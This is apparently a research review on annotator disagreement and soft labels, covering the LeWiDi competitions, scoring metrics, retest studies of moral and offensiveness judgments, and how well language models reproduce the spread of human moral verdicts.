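Manhattan distance does not work well for rating scales because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. In one item from the 2025 sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. A model that gets this distribution right except for predicting a 4 instead of the 3 has a Manhattan distance of 0.5, and so does a model that predicts a 6 instead of the 3.

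Wasserstein distance does distinguish them. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The first model puts a quarter of the probability one step from where it should be, so its distance is 0.25. The second puts it three steps away, so its distance is 0.75. With only two classes, the Manhattan distance is twice the Wasserstein distance, so both rank models the same way.

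### A drawback of the new scores

With few votes per item, Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence, whereas the best prediction under cross-entropy is always the true share. Suppose a dataset has many similar replies, each of which 80% of people would call ironic, and three annotators vote on each reply. All three say yes 51% of the time, so the median observed share is 100%. Predicting the median gives the lowest average distance, so a model that predicts 100% scores 0.40, slightly better than the 0.41 for a model that predicts 80%. With five votes, the same happens when more than 87% of people would say yes. Training with this score as the loss, as one of the 2025 teams did, therefore exaggerates large majorities, much as training on majority labels does.

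Neither cross-entropy nor Manhattan distance is sufficient on its own, because a model can score well on disputed items by staying close to an even split, as Kohli's heavily smoothed models did. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore adds a test of whether the model ranks contested items above uncontested ones and a form of calibration error that uses vote shares, both of which a constant prediction fails.

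### 2025: distributions and individuals

The third edition had two tasks. In one, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item. In the other, they predicted which label each annotator had chosen, which answers part of iLab's complaint about the 2023 scoring. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe four datasets:

- 7,036 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, with four to six ratings each from a pool of 872 people
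- 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit labelled for irony in nine languages, with about five votes each from a pool of 506 people
- 500 pairs of questions that the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrase each other
- 500 sentence pairs from VariErr NLI, without the later round in which annotators checked the explanations.

Fifty-three people registered and 15 teams submitted predictions. The table shows the three teams that ranked highest overall in both tasks. Lower scores are better. For individual labels, the score is the share of wrong predictions on irony and inference, and the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a fraction of the rating scale, on sarcasm and paraphrase.

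| Task | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most-frequent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distributions | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Irony, distributions | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Paraphrase, distributions | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, distributions | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Sarcasm, individuals | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Irony, individuals | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
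| Paraphrase, individuals | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference, individuals | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa used large language models. Opt-ICL first trained its model on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. To predict a person's label, it put as many of that person's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. DeMeVa used ten earlier labels per person. It got better results by choosing examples that covered the different answers than by choosing texts similar to the new one. The twinhter team fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model, on pairs of a text and an annotator.

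All three teams predicted the individual labels first and then counted them to obtain a distribution. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. The Opt-ICL team's tests partly support this. The examples of a person's earlier labels produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found.

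However, the overall ranking disadvantaged two teams that predicted distributions directly, because each entered only one dataset and the organisers filled in the missing results with the scores of random guesses. PromotionGo, which used no information about annotators, scored 0.428 on irony and tied statistically with Opt-ICL for first place. Its score also reflects averaging several models, training them directly on Manhattan distance and enlarging its data by translating texts into other languages and back. Uncertain (Mis)Takes tied with twinhter for first place on inference by estimating ambiguity from explanations that a language model wrote. So on the two datasets these teams entered, predicting individual annotators gave no clear advantage in predicting the distribution.

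Counting predicted labels instead of averaging probabilities can distort the distribution. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of answering "not ironic", counting their predicted labels makes them look unanimous. This may be why DeMeVa did better than twinhter on individual irony labels but worse on the distributions.

### Predicting individuals on irony and small panels

On irony, only Opt-ICL predicted individual annotators' labels significantly better than the baseline, which always gave the most frequent answer. The baseline was wrong for 31.6% of labels, and Opt-ICL was wrong for 28.9%. DeMeVa was wrong for 30.0%, which was not significantly different from the baseline.

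Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the irony task was hard because it had so many annotators. That can't be the whole reason, because Opt-ICL reduced the error on the sarcasm data from 0.239 to 0.156, even though that data had more annotators and only about 37 ratings per person, compared with about 186 for irony. One possible explanation is that people use a six-point scale differently, and a model can learn from a few examples that someone tends to give high ratings. The baseline was also weaker on sarcasm, because the constant answer with the smallest average distance is the median rating, which may not be the most frequent one.

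The largest gains came on the paraphrase and inference tasks, where the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels in writing. The leading teams gave these explanations to their models. An explanation often reveals the label, so if the test items also had explanations, the models could partly infer each annotator's label from them. The results would then be a poor guide to how well the models could predict the same four people's labels for new text without explanations.

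Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore rewarded learning those annotators' labeling habits and did not test predictions for new annotators.

### The missing comparison for moral data

None of the 13 datasets in the three editions contains moral verdicts. The 2023 datasets come closest because hate speech, misogyny and abuse are morally loaded categories, and the annotators of the Arabic tweets were chosen for their different political views. But each position had only one annotator, so a model can't separate a conservative view of sexism from the habits of the one conservative annotator. The annotators also followed written guidelines, which can limit how much their own values affect the labels.

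The organisers scored systems by cross-entropy in 2023 and by distances in 2025, so the scores cannot show whether soft labels helped more on these morally loaded datasets than on sarcasm or irony. More importantly, only the 2021 organisers published a comparison of majority and soft labels with the same model, using data on parts of speech, first mentions and photographs. Repeating that comparison on the four datasets from 2023 would take little work and would measure the gain on morally loaded labels, but it would not test moral verdicts.

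## How much of the disagreement is noise, from repeat labelling

Some people would vote differently if asked again a week later, but the training methods and competitions described so far treat each vote as the voter's view. Researchers can measure how often people change their answers by asking them twice. On hard moral cases, people do so roughly 10% to 30% of the time, about as often as when labelling offensiveness and toxicity. These rates don't show whether a change came from a mistake or from the person being torn.

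### Two panels with the same soft label

Suppose two panels of ten people judge whether an act was wrong, and five people in each panel say yes. In the first panel, everyone has a firm view and would give the same answer if asked again. In the second, everyone is undecided and picks yes or no at random. Both panels produce the soft label (0.5, 0.5), so a model trained on soft labels gets the same target from either one.

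A second round of votes separates them. The decided panel repeats all ten answers, while about half of the undecided panel change theirs.

An annotator model can learn only from the decided panel, because the best prediction for every annotator on the undecided panel is 50%. A single round covering many items gives partial evidence of whether disagreement is stable. If knowing the annotator helps to predict new votes, as Ren and colleagues found for moral concerns in tweets, some of the disagreement must be stable. The disagreement may still be stable if knowing the annotator doesn't help, because people can hold firm views on one item that their other votes do not reveal.

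For a yes-or-no question, let p_i be the chance that person i says yes on a given occasion, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. Two people picked at random disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of this over people is the retest rate. The retest rate divided by the rate of disagreement between people is the share of the variation in votes on an item that would remain even if a model predicted every p_i exactly. This share is 0 if each person always repeats their own answer, and 1 if everyone answers at random with equal chances of yes and no.

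### Retests on offensiveness and other text labels

Researchers in language processing rarely ask annotators to label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. For their own test, they chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Sixteen people labelled 50 of these items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The last column of the table is the retest rate divided by the disagreement between people.

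| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 31.7% | 25.6% | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 0.85 |
| Inference between sentences | 41.4% | 27.4% | 0.66 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 23.8% | 19.5% | 0.82 |

On offensiveness, people differed from their own earlier answers almost as often as they differed from one another. The rate of self-agreement was 74.4%, close to the 74.5% in an earlier study of hate speech that Abercrombie and colleagues cite. If these rates are typical of divisive items, knowing who is voting can explain only about a fifth of the variation in votes on offensiveness. The sample is small, though, and some of the changed answers may come from inattention.

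Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to sort items by the cause of disagreement. An item would be considered subjective if annotators disagreed with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they did both. To check this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed with each other little better than chance on two of the four tasks, and their final classifications did not match the measured rates. It is unclear from the experiment whether the scheme or the researchers' classifications were at fault.

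### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a much larger set, 100,696 repeat toxicity labels from a dataset of 1.8 million online comments released by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The goal was to score classifiers against each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers.

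Let f be the chance that a given vote differs from the voter's primary label. Two votes by the same person on a yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so the retest rate is r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Few people had labelled any one comment more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled comments with similar vote shares. Where 55% to 60% of votes were for "toxic", annotators changed their answer 29.1% of the time, and f was 0.176. If p is the observed share of votes for "toxic", the estimated share of primary labels is

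p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

A split of 60/40 therefore becomes about 65/35. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% and 28%, with the remaining 18% set aside, but that does not follow from its formula.)

The correction is small even though the retest rate is high. At a 60/40 split, two people disagree 48% of the time, so a retest rate of 29.1% is 0.61 of the disagreement rate. Yet if everyone gave their primary label, two people would still disagree 45% of the time. This is because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the vote shares, and a person who leans slightly towards "toxic" counts as a full vote for it once the flips are gone. A high retest rate limits how well a model can predict single votes, but it doesn't mean that people would agree with each other if they labelled consistently.

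Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares. They scored classifiers against all of these labels using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Labels used for scoring | Always predicts the majority label | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Estimated primary labels | 0.734 | 0.726 |
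| All votes, uncorrected | 0.697 | not reported |

The trained classifier did almost as well on this measure as any single-answer classifier could, but even the best possible one would often contradict individual annotators. Correcting for annotators changing their own answers recovered only 0.037 of the 0.303 that the majority predictor lost when it was scored against each person's vote. By this method's estimate, most of the loss comes from stable differences between people.

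To check the method, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most common answer as their primary label. The method estimated a flip rate of 0.112, close to the observed 0.101. The KL divergence from the distribution of primary labels was 0.66 before the correction and 0.38 after it, so more than half of the error remained.

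### Asking whether a reason still holds

A retest shows that an annotator changed their answer, but not which answer they would defend. VariErr NLI addresses this in its second round by having its four annotators judge the reasons for labels instead of labelling again. Each annotator reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, for the labels on 500 sentence pairs.

According to the first sentence of one pair, an unnamed group made little effort to convert local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia; according to the second, the Jesuit presence helped to convert local people. One annotator labelled the second sentence as both following from the first and contradicting it. On review, all four annotators, including that one, rejected the explanation for "follows", so Weber-Genzel and colleagues count that label as an error.

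| Labels kept | Share of explanations kept | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Upheld by their own author | 88.6% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Upheld by at least two of the other three annotators | 82.8% | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. Annotators withdrew few of their explanations, but the withdrawals were spread widely enough that 37.6% of the items had at least one label that counted as an error. Leonardelli and colleagues explain that the 2025 LeWiDi competition used only the first-round labels. It therefore partly rewarded teams for predicting labels that the same annotators later rejected.

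For moral verdicts, only the self-review would be a safe way to find errors. Other annotators can often point out a misreading when the question is what a sentence implies. But if one person thinks a lie was justified and three others reject the reason, the three may only be repeating the original disagreement, and deleting that person's label would bring back majority voting. Even the self-review can't fully separate errors from changes of mind, because the annotators saw one another's explanations and may have been persuaded by some of them.

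### Retests of moral verdicts

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study in which 288 people rated six dilemmas about killing one person to save five. They rated whether the agent should do it on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, ranging from 8% for the Transplant dilemma to 20% for the Gas dilemma. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint, which was labelled "neither". Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, so most reversals were more than a small shift around the middle of the scale.

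Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between the two sessions. This is within the range earlier studies reported for questionnaires about general moral principles, even though these dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other, which might make answers to them unusually unstable.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies (52 people analysed), each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

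Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients repeatedly, and measured how often each person made their own most common choice. People did so 99.0% to 99.6% of the time for three uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% of the time for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time for every pair.

These percentages are not retest rates, because someone who makes the same choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a retest rate of about 18% to 22% for the controversial pairs and 1% to 2% for the others.

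*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the same kind of choice, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If everyone departed 20% of the time, two answers from the same person would differ 32% of the time. Answers were most stable for pairs with few trade-offs, and people who weighed more features changed their answers more often.

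These rates overlap with the 26% for offensiveness and the roughly 21% for toxicity, which corresponds to Gordon and colleagues' average flip rate of 0.122. But on the controversial kidney pairs, people change their own answers on retest only 42% to 47% as often as two people disagree, compared with 81% for offensiveness. This suggests that more of the disagreement about kidneys is between people with settled views, which would give an annotator model more to learn.

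But this is not a fair comparison of moral and other labels. The kidney participants saw the same pairs up to 20 times, often twice in one sitting, and practice or memory may have made them more consistent. The offensiveness annotators saw each text only twice, two weeks apart. The studies also differed in how researchers chose items and screened participants. None of them asked the same people both a moral question and an offensiveness question about the same items, with the same interval between rounds.

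### When wavering is noise and when it is ambivalence

Carelessness does not explain most of the changes in people's answers about who should get a kidney. Wrong clicks should be about as common on easy pairs as on hard ones, so the 1% to 2% of answers that changed on easy pairs is a rough upper limit on how often they happen. In the larger study, Boerstler and colleagues also asked participants to confirm every choice, and participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they gave an answer other than their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Their answers changed most often when the features they cared about favoured the two patients almost equally.

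Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose either one without changing their principles. Other people do change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about similar choices in which four participants revised their view of whether a feature mattered while explaining it, two of them on whether a patient's dependents should count.

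Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both.

The right training target therefore depends partly on what the model is meant to predict. If the aim is to represent people's considered verdicts, changes in a person's answer caused by slips or fatigue are noise. Collecting votes from more people will not remove this noise from a soft label, because random flips move the shares towards an even split. If 90% of people would call an act wrong on reflection and each vote has an 8% chance of flipping, the expected split is 84/16 however many people vote. The majority label would be unaffected in this example if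 enough people vote. To reduce the noise in a soft label, researchers can ask each person several times and keep their usual answer, or correct the shares with Gordon and colleagues' formula.

The same wavering is worth keeping if the aim is to predict what people will say when asked, or which cases leave them torn. If someone condemns an act on six days out of ten, 60% is an accurate prediction, and replacing it with a firm "wrong" discards that information. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a fact-checker who changes an answer might accept either one. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts ambivalence as part of the "noise" in its account of their work. The correction fails for the undecided panel because people who answer by tossing a coin have no primary label to recover, and with f at 0.5 the formula divides by zero.

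Models are worse at predicting people whose answers vary. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied than for those who were stable on both. This result does not separate noise from ambivalence either, since both make single choices harder to predict.

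If 20% of answers change on retest, everyone could have an 11% chance of departing from their usual answer on each vote. Alternatively, 40% of people could be choosing at random between two answers while the rest always answer the same way, or 20% could have changed their minds for good between the two rounds. Further rounds can distinguish a lasting change from repeated switching, but not whether reflection or fatigue caused it. To learn the cause, researchers need the reasons people give, as in VariErr, or a way for people to say that they are undecided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) treats indecision as an answer, with options such as flipping a coin. Such an option would let annotators report ambivalence in a single round, but it would miss people who feel certain each time and still change their answer.

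## How well language models reproduce the spread of moral verdicts

Chatbots that people ask for moral advice run on general-purpose language models, which developers have seldom trained on vote distributions. When researchers ask these models the same moral question many times, the models' answers usually match people's on cases where people agree, but vary much less than people's on divisive cases. The main studies of this gap tested models from 2024 and 2025, so its size may have changed. They also do not show that training on majority labels caused it.

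### Reading a distribution from a language model

Researchers have three common ways of getting a distribution from one model.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answers are A and B, researchers can read off the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to one.
- **Repeated sampling.** Researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers.
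- **Stated percentages.** Researchers ask the model how a group of people would divide, and it writes something like "A: 60%, B: 40%".

The first two methods agree if the model answers immediately and researchers sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated sampling shows almost no spread. If the model reasons before it answers, its token probabilities depend on that reasoning, and only repeated sampling shows how the verdict varies across different lines of reasoning.

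The percentages a model states can differ from its token probabilities, because the model writes them as text and nothing ties the two together. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. Averaged over three models, the stated percentages and the token probabilities gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, averaged 0.77 for people on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

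Stated percentages usually come closer to the human distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that they tended to be more accurate than repeated sampling on behavioural tasks. But a flat distribution can score well by accident. In Liu and colleagues' test, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolians' answers better than those of almost any other country, apparently because Mongolians' answers were close to uniform. On factual questions about animals, *Depth or Description?* (2026) found that stated percentages did worse than token probabilities, with similar accuracy but more confident errors.

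The methods also measure different things. Asking for a verdict measures the model's own answer, while asking for percentages measures its prediction of how people would answer. A model could correctly predict that people split 60/40 and still give the same verdict every time, as a well-informed person might.

### Everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to compare models with commenters on the r/AmItheAsshole forum. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and kept only verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong. To prevent models from reproducing memorised verdicts, they used GPT-4o mini to rewrite each post as a neutral story. They dropped any story that the model still identified as coming from the forum in at least one of three checks. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average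 of 32 each.

Russo and colleagues prompted each model to act as an impartial moral evaluator, call the behaviour "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and explain why. They repeated the prompt once for every human verdict. Their score is the absolute difference between the shares of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable". For example, if 55% of human verdicts and 85% of a model's verdicts were "acceptable", the score is 0.30.

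| Model or method | Released | Average gap at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models mixed | | 0.22 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 2024 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 2024 | 0.34 |

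These gaps are large compared with those from simple guessing strategies. The dilemmas are spread evenly between a 50/50 split and unanimity, so the average majority is about 75%. Always predicting 50/50 would therefore give an average gap of about 0.25, as would always predicting the majority verdict with complete certainty. Only o1, o3-mini and the mixed panel did better than that, and only slightly. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still have an average gap of about 0.08, because sampling error affects both the 32 human verdicts and the 32 model answers.

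The models came close to the human verdicts on dilemmas where more than 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixed panel, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Always predicting 50/50 would miss by only about 0.05 on these dilemmas. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender did not help, and the average gaps for two versions of this prompt were 0.27 and 0.29. Some of the gap could arise because the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged neutral rewrites.

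### A narrower set of values

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a classifier to extract values from the explanations and grouped them into 60 categories, such as honesty, care and freedom. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's, and nine of the ten were the same on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since models tend to write in general terms that a classifier can easily sort, while commenters often argue from the details of the story.

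In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) found that models answering 500 moral questions often chose the same label as most annotators but gave different reasons, putting more or less weight than the annotators did on harm, promises or what someone deserves. A model could therefore match the split in people's verdicts without reflecting the considerations that divide them.

### Varying the values in the prompt

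Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap with a prompting method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It leaves the model unchanged and varies what the model is told to care about:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across the whole dataset.
2. For each topic, such as family or work, draw a distribution over values from a Dirichlet distribution centred on those overall frequencies.
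3. For each answer needed, sample a profile of a few values with weights from the topic's distribution.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma accordingly.

The average gap fell from 0.22 for the mixed panel to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the dilemmas with the least agreement. The ten values the models mentioned most fell from 81.6% of all mentions to 51.3%. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory did not improve on the mixed panel, so the more specific values seem to matter.

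The reported gaps are surprisingly small. The overall figure of 0.08 is about what a perfect model would score. On an evenly divided dilemma with 32 human verdicts and 32 independent model answers, even a perfect model would have an average gap of about 0.10 by chance, twice the 0.05 that Russo and colleagues report. They may have compared averages over many dilemmas, where errors in opposite directions cancel out, but that would be weaker evidence that the method predicts how people divide on a particular story. They also calculated the value frequencies from all the human explanations in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas. A test on new dilemmas, with more answers for each, would show how much of the improvement is real.

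### Who should get the kidney

Dickerson and colleagues asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. In their first experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependents. The experiment used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human participants, and nine of the pairs differed in only one feature. Each model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, as the participants had done in one sitting, and repeated this 60 times at a temperature of 1.

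People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. Dickerson and colleagues give this figure for eight models, ranging from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other six were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, from 2025.

The models also weighed the features differently from people. In a second experiment, both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of how much that patient drank or whether they had had cancer. On the controversial pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models sometimes preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. Raising the temperature would make such a model's answers more varied, but they would still favour that patient more often than not.

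Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but the models still rarely declined to pick a patient.

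Dickerson and colleagues want to know whether a system that many people will query gives answers in the same proportions as people do. They are not treating the model as a population, they say in response to the concern that it is unfair to expect one model to vary as much as a crowd. The proportions matter if the model stands in for survey respondents, or if millions of people take its advice and all hear the same side. But consistency alone is not a defect in moral judgment. Individual people change their answers on controversial kidney pairs only about a fifth of the time, so a person with firm views would also look very uniform beside a crowd.

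### What instruction tuning changes

Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers, including choices about whose lives to spare in the Moral Machine experiment. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than giving every answer the same probability.

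Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and instruction-tuned models did worse than base models on the most divisive questions. The two did equally well at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split on a question with two answers. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning raises scores by 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and lowers them by 1.7 points by making the models' distributions less spread out.

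However, they used token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the instruction-tuned ones, because stated percentages gave much better results for instruction-tuned models. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the method. It also covers many subjects, so it does not show that tuning does more harm on moral questions than on others. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, scored 40.8. The leading models did worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices than on ordinary survey questions.

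No study appears to have measured the spread of moral verdicts in a model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only on surveys of opinions and reading preferences. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026, but on how they rate people's motives and character, which is a different task from judging whether an act was acceptable.

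### Training language models on distributions

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on more than 40 data sources with varied answers, including survey responses, individual preferences and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task and lists many answers, often from the same person, in random order. The loss is cross-entropy, computed only on the answers. As with stochastic label sampling, the model learns the distribution from single answers. Training stops after one pass, which limits memorisation.

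Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Qwen3 14B (2025), and tested the models on seven held-out datasets. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence, where lower is better) from the target distribution, averaged over the three models.

| Test data | Instruction-tuned | Base | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
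| Agreement with contested opinions (Habermas) | 0.371 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| International opinion surveys | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Interest in reading particular books | 0.306 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| All seven datasets | 0.228 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning did far better than ordinary instruction tuning but only slightly better than no tuning at all. In these rows, it improved on the base models most for random draws and hardly at all for contested opinions, which are the closest to moral data. Sorensen and colleagues used token probabilities for every model, which probably makes the instruction-tuned models look worse than if they had been asked to state percentages. The method was also part of the winning system in the 2025 LeWiDi competition, but Sorensen and Choi (2025) found in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* that it clearly helped on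 only one of the four datasets.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, on soft labels: the share of respondents who chose each answer in American opinion surveys. On new questions, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the respondents' was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model and 0.17 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts only a model's confidence, so lower confidence alone does not explain the gain. But Jo did not train a version on majority answers for comparison, and the surveys covered political and social attitudes in general rather than moral questions specifically.

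In the closest experiment on moral verdicts, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions by each person. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3 14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%. A simple decision tree trained on the patients' features reached 77.6%, so about 77% may be close to the limit for a model that does not know who is deciding.

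When a coin flip was available, the fine-tuned models sometimes chose it, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had not. The models also missed more than 75% of the coin flips people made. Dickerson and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration and suggest that training may need to match the distribution of choices explicitly. Neither conclusion follows. If people flip a coin on 20% of decisions for every pair of patients, a model that also flips 20% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet 80% of its coin flips fall on decisions where the person chose a patient, and it misses 80% of people's flips. Training on every individual decision also already targets the true shares. Comparing predicted and actual shares for each pair would test calibration better.

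Fine-tuning on human judgments can also teach a model little more than the most common answer. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), fine-tuning made Phi-4 14B much more accurate at predicting some judgments of fairness, but only because the model started answering "Yes" every time.

### Did majority labels cause the gap?

Majority labels could plausibly contribute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how developers train reward models to predict the majority preference, often removing or downweighting comparisons that raters disagree on. The reward models score a chatbot's possible responses, and the chatbot learns from those scores, which don't record the disagreement.

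But its answers can also become too uniform when the reward model learns from every vote. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the model that reward training aims at:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)).

Here π_base(y) is the base model's probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and β is larger when developers let the model move further from the base model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer verdict A to verdict B. A reward model that fits all their votes typically gives A a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the base model also chooses A 60% of the time, its odds of choosing A are 1.5 to 1. With β = 10, training multiplies those odds by exp(4.05), or about 58, so the trained model chooses A 99% of the time. With β = 1 and a base model at 50/50, it would choose A 60% of the time. Majority labels would exaggerate the difference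 in reward, but strong training can nearly eliminate the minority verdict even without them.

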